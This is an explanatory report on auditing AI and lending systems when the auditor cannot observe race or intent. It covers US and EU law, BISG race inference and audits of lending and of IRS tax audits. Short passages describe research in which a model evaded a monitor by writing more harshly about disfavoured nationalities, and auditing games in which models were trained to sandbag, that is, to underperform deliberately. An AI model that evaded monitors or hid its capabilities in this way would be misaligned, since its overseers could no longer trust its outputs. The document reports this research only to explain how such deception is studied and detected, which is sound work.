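# Auditing AI systems for properties the auditor is not allowed to observe

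## What an audit needs to know and why it may be out of reach

An audit of an AI system is an independent check of whether the system does what its makers, the law or the public expect of it. The result often depends on a fact, about people or about the system itself, that the auditor is not allowed to observe. Consumer lending in the United States is the standard example. Federal law bars credit card and car loan companies from discriminating by race and, with narrow exceptions, from asking applicants their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes how this leaves lenders having to show that race makes no difference to their decisions without any record of applicants' race.

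Mortgage lending shows what an audit can measure when lenders record race. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask about race when someone applies for a mortgage on a main home, although the applicant may decline to answer. Mortgage lenders also report such data to the government, which publishes much of it. Using this data, *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) analyzed more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants, after allowing for the choice of lender and the applicants' finances. A card company that has never asked about race cannot run that comparison on its own customers.

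The same difficulty arises with private conversations, with illegal or classified material a model might produce, and with whether a model meant to deceive its testers.

### What the auditor measures

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, carried out for accountability. Independent assessors work apart from the team that built the system, but they may be employees of the same company or a firm under contract to it. They may also be journalists or academics with no contract, who usually struggle to get the information they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the companies that build the most capable AI systems, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of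 a system or company more broadly. Both require evidence to compare with the claim or the standard.

In a discrimination audit the evidence concerns an outcome and an attribute. The outcome, written Y, is 1 if a person gets the favourable decision, such as a loan, and 0 if not. The attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race, sex or religion on which the law restricts discrimination, hence the usual name "protected attribute". The average of Y within a group is simply that group's approval rate. Demographic disparity is the gap between two such averages:

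δ = E(Y | A = a) − E(Y | A = b)

Here a is the advantaged group, b is the disadvantaged group, and E(Y | A = a) is the average outcome in group a. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with 200 invented applicants, 100 from each group, who live in two neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood | Group a: applicants | Group a: approved | Group b: applicants | Group b: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 49 (70%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
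| Low income | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |

The disparity is 55% minus 45%, or 10 percentage points. This does not by itself show that the lending is unfair. Within each neighbourhood, the lender approves group b more often than group a, and group b has a lower approval rate overall only because most of its members live where incomes are low. An auditor needs each group's approval rate before arguing about whether this pattern is unfair.

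Without race, the table shows only 73 approvals among 100 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 27 among 100 in the low-income one. If the auditor knows only that each group has 100 members, δ could be anything from −100 points, with every loan going to group b, to +100, with every loan going to group a. If the auditor also learns the racial mix of applicants in each neighbourhood, the range narrows. The high-income neighbourhood has only 70 applicants from group a, so at least 3 of its 73 loans went to group b. Similar arithmetic limits δ to between −14 and +94 points, but the auditor still cannot tell which group had the higher approval rate.

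Auditors often compare true and false positive rates across groups as well as approval rates, because a model can approve two groups equally often and still make more of its mistakes about one of them. If a model approves the applicants it expects to repay, its true positive rate is its approval rate among people who would repay, and its false positive rate is its approval rate among people who would not. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) computes both rates for every group and reports the larger of the two gaps between groups, a measure called equalized odds. For a detector, say of lies or illegal images, the true positive rate is called sensitivity, and specificity is the share of innocent cases the detector does not flag, or one minus the false positive rate.

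Measuring error rates requires more information than measuring the approval gap. The auditor needs to know each person's group and also whether the model's prediction about that person was correct, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

That truth is called ground truth. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant checking a landmark in an aerial image against the landmark itself. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers on lying use it for what they know by observation or measurement rather than by inference. Of the 289 reports on automated lie detection that the paper reviews, only 36 used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check, for instance because participants were describing an object or a video. Another 110 told people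 to lie or to be honest and assumed they complied, and 75 inferred who was lying from signs such as court decisions or the impressions of raters. A reported accuracy is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and detectors scored an estimated 5.7 percentage points higher where the labels rested on instructions to participants than where researchers could verify each statement.

### Four reasons the fact may be out of reach

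**The law may forbid collecting the data.** Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. One exception allows a lender to ask in order to test itself, if it tells applicants that they need not answer. Lenders' duty not to discriminate has also narrowed. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that since July 2026 the CFPB's rules no longer treat a neutral policy with unequal effects as a breach of the federal credit discrimination act. Lenders can still be liable for intentional discrimination and under housing and state law, as a commentary on Mondaq notes.

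**Demographic data may be missing even where collecting it is lawful.** Andrus and Spitzer (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people working in or near algorithmic fairness and found that practitioners often lack the demographic data they feel they need to detect bias. Tomar lists the ordinary causes: the institution never asked, people declined to answer, or its records contradict one another. LinkedIn asks its members through a voluntary survey, but Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, report that the answers cover only about 6% of its US members. That is still a lot of people. The main worry is that members choose whether to respond, so a disparity among those who did may not hold among those who did not.

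**The auditor may be barred from viewing the material itself.** A chat service may hold conversations that would show how its model treats users in distress, but those users never agreed to let a stranger read them. An image that would prove a generator's safeguards had failed may be illegal to possess. Evidence about weapons can itself be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how their systems might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear harm, because publishing them could help people who want to cause such harm. In these cases the record exists, and someone other than the auditor has lawful access to it or could be given it.

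**The fact an audit needs may not exist.** *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label an example of it, a researcher has to say what the model believes and what its goal is. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult at best, and that for current language models these questions may have no determinate answer.

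In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which then made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. Since the applications were synthetic, anyone with the dataset could measure the disparity. But nobody could tell directly whether the model had planned to conceal something or had merely acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation would be needed to tell.

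This last obstacle differs from the others because there may be nobody to ask about a model's intent. A card company's applicants know their own race, as do LinkedIn members who haven't disclosed theirs, and a sealed chat log has at least a sender and a recipient. An auditor could in principle check an estimate by asking these people. Researchers can change the scenario and watch whether the model's behaviour shifts as a planner's would, but the result is another inference about motive, which they can't check against a known answer.

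### Four answers and where they part

Regulators have tended to estimate the unobserved property from a proxy, an observable stand-in such as a surname or an address. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines these two proxies to give a probability for each race or ethnicity. Some researchers propose drawing on other public records. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers a bank whose files contain applicants' occupations but not their ethnicity, and joins those files to census-style data that contain both. Inference is attractive because nobody has to answer a question and the audit can cover every past decision.

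Another answer is to entrust the fact to an independent body. Airbnb did something similar in Project Lighthouse, which measured whether hosts accept guests of different perceived races at different rates. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, an outside partner estimated the demographics and helped with the computation. Brundage and colleagues, who want a professional auditing industry for AI, make a similar proposal for company secrets. They suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

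Cryptographers and privacy engineers would rather nobody saw the data. In LinkedIn's system, two parts of the company exchange encrypted records and compute on them together. Only totals come out, and neither part learns any member's estimated race alongside that member's results. Random noise added to the survey answers beforehand further protects members' privacy. The system still relies on BISG to estimate race, so an audit can keep the data hidden and still depend on inference.

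The remaining approach is to test with invented cases, where the auditor knows the truth by construction. A tester can send a lender two fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This suits those who dislike classifying real people. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) sets out the social risks that collecting demographic data poses to individuals and communities. AI safety researchers use invented cases because they have few alternatives. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used them to study sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those. The correct answers were known because the first team had built the differences into the models.

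Supporters of these approaches disagree about three things. The first is how much error inference introduces. In the loan table above, an auditor who assumed that everyone belongs to the majority group of their neighbourhood would report a disparity of 46 percentage points (73% minus 27%), when the true figure is 10. Better proxies and better arithmetic reduce such errors, but supporters disagree about how much, and about whether the auditor can tell if the remaining error overstates or understates the disparity.

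These ways of protecting people's data also differ in how they limit the results and in whom people must trust. Noise obscures small differences, and voluntary surveys miss people who don't respond. Airbnb's guests had to trust the outside partner as well as Airbnb. LinkedIn used no outside partner, but both sides of its encrypted exchange belong to LinkedIn, so the cryptography gives outsiders who doubt the company less assurance than they might expect.

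The third disagreement, sharpest for deception, is over whether error rates measured on invented cases hold for real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and they acknowledge that a model which sandbagged through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to resist detection. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about models trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. A detector might recognise this triggered behaviour but miss a model that lies because it has worked out what its listener will believe.

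## What the law lets an auditor collect or infer

The law treats collecting an attribute, inferring it and using it in a decision as separate acts, and permission for one rarely extends to the others. A lender might ask an applicant's race or estimate it from a surname and address, then restrict the answer to compliance staff or let it influence who gets the loan. American credit law is strictest about asking. European data protection law also covers estimates, and since July 2026 it has had a wider exception for testing AI systems for bias.

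### Asking about race in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bans lenders from asking applicants their race, with exceptions for mortgages and self-tests. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote other parts of the regulation in April 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the bureau did not change the provisions on what a lender may ask.

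When the bureau published its amendments as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it explained why a law against discrimination bans certain questions. If a lender asks about marital status or age without a reason the Act permits, the question is itself direct evidence that the lender may have considered the answer.

The Act lets lenders ask about some protected characteristics and use some in credit decisions. A lender may ask about marital status to work out its legal rights over a particular loan, and it may count age in a credit score if the scoring system is statistically sound. Lenders may not consider race in ordinary lending decisions, even if they are mortgage lenders and have it on file.

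Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could get around this by setting up a special purpose credit program for people its normal standards would probably exclude, limiting the program to members of a particular race or sex, and asking applicants whether they qualified. The amended rule no longer lets for-profit lenders choose participants by race, colour, national origin or sex.

A separate CFPB rule adds a duty to collect data on applications for small-business credit. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to start complying.

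### Estimating race, and two meanings of "proxy"

Regulation B's ban applies to asking applicants about race, and a lender can estimate race without asking, using the surname and address already in its files. Several commenters who supported the 2026 amendments still wanted the bureau to confirm that lenders could keep using such estimates to check their own compliance. They argued that lenders would still be responsible for the effects of their policies under other federal and state laws. Some lenders also want to know whom they are reaching because the Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to serve the areas where they do business.

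The word "proxy" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. To an auditor, a proxy is a surname or address that helps to estimate race for a test. In discrimination law, it is usually a neutral-looking criterion, such as a neighbourhood, that stands in for race in a lender's decision. The bureau's amended commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designed or applied as proxies to favour or disfavour a group. An address can therefore help an auditor test for discrimination even when it would be an unlawful reason for refusing a loan.

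*CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) predicts that lenders will put more of their testing effort into finding these criteria. Lenders will still need demographic data, because they can't tell whether a criterion tracks race without comparing it with applicants' actual or estimated race.

### The end of the effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", which lawyers usually call disparate impact. Under this test, a policy that applied the same criteria to everyone was still unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In the example of 200 applicants, the 10-point gap in approval rates is the sort of evidence that would start such a case. The lender would probably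 respond that it based its decisions on income.

The bureau abolished the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Only liability for disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, remains under the Act.

The bureau argues mainly from the credit act's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind, provided that this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and a home can become unavailable without anyone intending it. The credit act has no similar phrase. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the bureau believes does not refer to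 effects. The bureau also faults the Federal Reserve Board for relying solely on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977.

The bureau also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, and will drop some that would have given more people access to credit. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

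Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate-impact doctrine, and that Congress wrote the Equal Credit Opportunity Act shortly afterwards. A 1976 Senate report cites *Griggs* as a guide and leaves courts free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

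Their best textual evidence comes from *Inclusive Communities* itself. The Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans and similar transactions, which does not mention effects. The bureau answered that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination, and that the credit act has no comparable exemption. But it acknowledged in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after passing the original section, which makes it weaker evidence of what the section first meant.

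Lower courts had tended to agree with the critics, though without much analysis. The bureau counted two federal appeals courts that had found that the credit act covers disparate impact and two more that had assumed it does without deciding the question.

The change alters what a measured disparity can prove. Under the old rule, an audit that found a large gap with no business justification established most of a disparate-impact claim. Under the new rule, such a finding can at best help to show intent, which state attorneys general, members of Congress and consumer groups all described as difficult to prove, particularly where an AI model makes the decision. Industry commenters were divided on how much statistics should still count. One accepted that some elements of a disparate-impact claim could be useful evidence of intentional discrimination. Another wanted the bureau to declare that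 statistical imbalances alone were not enough. A third said regulators had abused disparate impact, citing the bureau's past allegations against car lenders, which relied on BISG estimates of borrowers' race.

Other federal agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

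### Where effects still count

The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and borrowers can sue under it. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC argues that disparate-impact claims would survive because the Supreme Court has upheld them under the Act.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, liability for disparate impact now depends mainly on state law. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The trade association AFSA reports in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois and New Jersey have acted to preserve or strengthen this liability, and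 that a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

As a result, lenders' legal duties don't always match the data they have. Federal law still holds mortgage lenders, which have records of race, responsible for unintended disparities. A credit card company has no such records, but in New York it may be held responsible for a disparity it can measure only with a self-test or an estimate.

In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states wrote in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact claims remain legal and enforceable. They argued that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and they listed data collection among the tools that help organisations make sure their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new rights or obligations, so a lender could not cite it as permission to ask a question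 that Regulation B forbids.

Federal pressure also affects some state enforcement. According to National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026), 15 states and the District of Columbia sued the Department of Housing and Urban Development in March. They allege that it made funding for state and local agencies conditional on limiting enforcement of protections broader than the federal ones.

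Two lawsuits seek to overturn the bureau's rule, but a decision is some way off. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Its writers expect the case to reach the Supreme Court, where they think the bureau may well win. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund.

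Some state and city rules deal directly with inferred demographics, but they differ. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits. In 2023 guidance, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told auditors not to use inferred or imputed demographic data. Colorado's insurance regulator proposed nearly the opposite that year, in a draft rule that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and test for disparities. Estimating race would have let Colorado's tests cover every applicant, but with some misclassified. New York's audits avoid those errors but leave out candidates who never stated their race.

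### Europe's exception for finding bias

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with data, so the ban can cover estimating someone's ethnicity as well as recording it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 9 to information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation.

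One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another, in Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only under a law that provides for it, so a company can't decide for itself that its audit qualifies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied such a law, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. Article 10(5) let providers process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and for judging whether someone can repay a loan. Article 10(5) did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a bank that bought its credit-scoring system from another company could not rely on the exception to test how the system treated the bank's customers.

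In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a. The change has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The lawmakers reasoned that bias can arise from how a deployer uses a system, and from tools outside the high-risk class, such as some that score applications for public permits.

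An organisation that relies on Article 4a has to comply with the GDPR and also meet all six of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
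- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have done the job.

The permission covers finding and correcting bias. It gives a bank no right to consider ethnicity when deciding whether to lend.

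Under these conditions, a company must consider whether synthetic data would be enough before it uses real people's ethnicity data. The ban on sharing is a serious obstacle to independent audits. Article 4a names providers and deployers but not outside auditors, so a bank that gave its ethnicity records to an independent body would appear to breach the fourth condition. A contractor working strictly on the bank's instructions might not count as another party, but that argument is harder to make the more independent the auditor is. Once the original records are deleted, nobody can check a disputed result against them.

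The wording of Article 4a covers much of the monitoring done after a system has gone on the market, although the article does not mention such monitoring. It applies to deployers, who work with systems already in use. It also gives special weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. In lending, for example, the repayment records of the people a model approves may be used to train the next model.

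Providers of high-risk systems are in a less certain position, because their permission refers to the Act's duties to look for and correct bias in the data used to train, validate and test a system. The broader permission, not tied to those duties, covers deployers of high-risk systems but not their providers. A company that wanted to check a credit-scoring model a year after selling it would have to argue that the check still fell under those duties, or leave the work to the banks that use the model.

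Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to test for bias. The AI Act does impose such duties on providers of high-risk systems, although the 2026 regulation postponed them. Lawmakers made the legal basis available earlier so that those providers could prepare.

Europe's data protection authorities had wanted tighter limits. The original proposal would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data, with appropriate safeguards, according to a summary by the Council of the European Union. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They asked for robust safeguards and a clearly defined scope, the National Law Review reports. They also wanted to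 limit the exception to cases where the processing was strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The final text requires strict necessity but sets a lower bar for seriousness. For most systems, it is enough that the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

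## Inferring the attribute from names, addresses and other proxies

Inference lets a regulator examine past decisions at a company that has no demographic records, using only the names and addresses in its files. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the bureau did this when it tested car loans and other non-mortgage credit for discrimination.

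Earlier methods usually relied on one proxy at a time. The Federal Reserve, for example, used a census list of Spanish surnames to pick out car buyers who were probably Hispanic. In 2009 the statistician Marc Elliott and colleagues published BISG, which combines surname and address, and tested it on the members of a health plan.

### How BISG combines a surname and an address

The Census Bureau publishes a list of 151,671 surnames that at least 100 people had in 2000, with the racial make-up of each. About 73% of Americans named Smith are White and 22% are Black. BISG starts from these percentages and adjusts them using the share of each racial group's national population that lives in the person's neighbourhood. This is normally a census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents.

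Write r for race, s for surname and g for place. Among people with surname s, the share who are of race r and live in place g is P(r | s) × P(g | r, s). Dividing by the total for all races gives the probability the auditor wants:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s)

The sum runs over the six racial and ethnic categories in the census list. This is Bayes's rule, and it is always true, but the census tables don't supply P(g | r, s), which would be, say, the share of Black people named Smith who live in one particular neighbourhood. BISG substitutes P(g | r), the share of all Black people who live there:

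P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The substitution is exact if surname and place are independent given race. For example, once the auditor knows that someone is Black, learning that their surname is Smith must not help predict where they live.

Suppose 70% of the people with a given surname belong to group a and 30% to group b. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that holds 0.1% of all members of group a and 0.4% of all members of group b. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for group a and 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012 for group b. The probability that the applicant belongs to group b is therefore 0.0012 / (0.0007 + 0.0012), or about 63%. Group a was more likely based on the surname alone, but adding the neighbourhood makes group b more likely because its members are four times as likely to live there.

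P(g | r) is easy to confuse with the neighbourhood's racial mix. If group a were ten times as large as group b nationally, most residents of this neighbourhood would belong to group a, and the answer would still be 63%. The surname percentages already reflect the sizes of the two groups, so multiplying them by the neighbourhood's racial mix would count those sizes twice.

The CFPB gives a real example, using a whole state as the location to keep the arithmetic simple. California is home to 6% of the country's Black adults and 28% of its Hispanic adults. Knowing that a person named Smith lives there lowers the probability that they are Black from 22% to 17% and raises the probability that they are Hispanic from under 2% to just over 5%.

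### Where independence fails, and what first names add

People of the same race who share a surname often live near one another. Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who built LinkedIn's system, give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more likely than Asian Americans in general to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The census category for Asian Americans covers people of Korean, Indian and many other origins, whose surnames and neighbourhoods differ.

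Suppose members of group b with the invented applicant's surname cluster in the neighbourhood, so that 1.2% of them live there rather than 0.4%. The true probability of group b is then 0.0036 / 0.0043, or 84%, but BISG still gives 63%. In places where few of them live, BISG overestimates the probability. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a remedy proposed by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, which uses the joint frequencies of surnames and places from state voter files instead of assuming that the two are unrelated.

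A variant called BIFSG adds first names. It multiplies each product by P(f | r), the share of the racial group that has first name f. If 0.2% of group a and 0.05% of group b have the applicant's first name, the probability of group b drops from 63% to 30%. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, chose this version because first names identify Black Americans better than surnames do. But BIFSG requires a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and address are all independent given race. Its first-name data come from mortgage applicants, who are not representative of the country. LinkedIn leaves first names out and uses only census tables.

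### Accuracy for individuals

Mortgage records are well suited to testing the method because applicants report their race. The CFPB started with 216,798 applications from 2011 and 2012 and dropped 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. It then compared BISG's estimates for the rest with the race applicants had reported. The dropped applications are unlikely to be a random sample, since the list leaves out many minority surnames because too few people hold them (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*).

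The results for the remaining 190,435 applicants were as follows.

| Group | Reported share | BISG estimate of share | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 94% |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 95% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 94% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 97% |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 68% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68% |

Ranking accuracy, which statisticians call the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group has a higher estimated probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would score 50%. BISG ranks people well for the four largest groups and poorly for the other two. Combining surname and address helps most with Black applicants, for whom the surname alone scores 87% and the address alone 90%. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, nearly all the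 accuracy comes from the surname. In *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018), Zhang, an economist at the federal regulator of national banks, also found that BISG predicted mortgage applicants' reported race better than the other proxies tested.

A method can rank people well and still misclassify many of them. Of the 11,871 applicants who reported being Black, only 39% had an estimated probability of being Black of 80% or more, and 12% had a probability below 10%. An auditor who classified everyone at 80% or above as Black would miss most Black applicants, and about one in nine of the people classified as Black would not be Black. With the same cut-off for Hispanic applicants, the auditor would correctly identify 65% of them.

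The bureau therefore adds up the probabilities instead of using a cut-off. Two applicants who each have a 50% chance of being Black count as one Black applicant between them. This recovers the people a cut-off would lose, but the resulting total of 14,262 Black applicants is still 20% too high. The bureau says this is probably because census tables describe the whole population, in which 12% of adults are Black, while only about 6% of mortgage applicants are. Surnames and addresses don't show which residents of a neighbourhood apply for mortgages.

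### The case against Ally

By the time the bureau published this test, it had already used BISG in the federal government's largest car-loan discrimination settlement, with Ally Financial. Ally, which buys loans that car dealers arrange, set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk and let the dealer charge more. According to the CFPB's 2013 consent order, dealers could add up to 2.5 percentage points on loans of five years or less and 2 points on longer ones, and Ally paid them out of the extra interest. The government argued that this discretion led to higher prices for minority borrowers.

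Investigators had no record of Ally borrowers' race. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critique by the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics, describes how the CFPB estimated the probability that each borrower with a listed surname belonged to each racial group, then summed the probabilities. A Ms Smith in one Washington neighbourhood counted as 0.747 of a White borrower and 0.204 of a Black one. The trade magazine F&I Showroom reports that the Justice Department reviewed more than 1.21 million loans.

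Goodwin's *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013), a law firm's client alert, reports that the two agencies concluded Black borrowers had paid 0.29 percentage points more in interest than White borrowers. A Justice Department official told reporters that the average Black borrower paid over $300 extra over the life of the loan, and the average Hispanic or Asian borrower over $200 extra, according to American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*. In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties, while denying the allegations. The CFPB said more than 235,000 borrowers were affected.

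Damages have to be paid to particular people, and a sum of probabilities doesn't identify them. The settlement administrator eventually identified about 301,000 eligible borrowers and co-borrowers, according to Legal Newsline's *Ally Financial pays $80 million to consumers over discriminatory practices allegations*.

A study commissioned by the lenders' trade association found significant bias and high error rates in the bureau's proxy, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014). The bureau's own mortgage test partly supports this criticism, at least about the number of Black borrowers. But an inflated count does not show that the 0.29-point gap was inflated too, since the gap depends on which borrowers the method misclassified and what they paid. Critics also objected that the public did not know whether the bureau had accounted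 for legitimate influences on interest rates, which perfect records of race would not have resolved.

The case relied on disparate impact, which the bureau's 2026 rule removed from the credit act. The bureau's page on the settlement, *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*, now opens with a notice about the change.

### Racial disparities in tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race either. Elzayn and colleagues, from several universities, the Treasury and the IRS, wanted to know whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. They used BIFSG to estimate race for about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000.

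Each return i has an estimated probability bᵢ that the main filer is Black, and an outcome Yᵢ, which is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. The team calculated the disparity in two ways. The first weights each return by its probability:

Audit rate for Black taxpayers = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ

The rate for everyone else uses 1 − bᵢ in place of bᵢ, and the disparity is the difference between the two rates. The second method fits a straight line to audits against bᵢ. The line's slope is the predicted difference in audit rate between taxpayers who are certainly Black (bᵢ = 1) and those who are certainly not (bᵢ = 0).

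These methods can err in opposite directions. If two taxpayers each have a 50% chance of being Black, but only one is Black and the IRS audits only that one, weighting assigns half the audit to each group and so understates the disparity. Taxpayers of any race may also be more likely to be audited if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, for example because incomes there are lower. The straight line attributes that extra risk to race and so exaggerates the disparity.

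If both patterns are present, the true value lies between the two estimates. To check whether they are, Treasury economists matched the tax data to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters have stated their race. Both patterns held in the roughly 2.5 million matches. The team notes that without assuming both patterns hold, the same data could not even rule out that Black taxpayers faced fewer audits than others.

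The weighted estimate of the disparity was 0.81 percentage points and the straight-line estimate was 1.34, when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Estimating race from address alone, which avoids any assumption about names, left the result largely unchanged, as did leaving out returns with missing names or addresses. Data from 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 gave similar results. Voter records from six other states supported the two key patterns, although fewer taxpayers could be matched there.

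Differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, accounted for 70% to 73% of the disparity. Only about a fifth arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more. For people who did not claim the credit, the disparity was much smaller, and the bounds are less reliable because the true disparity among the North Carolina voters was slightly larger than the supposed upper limit.

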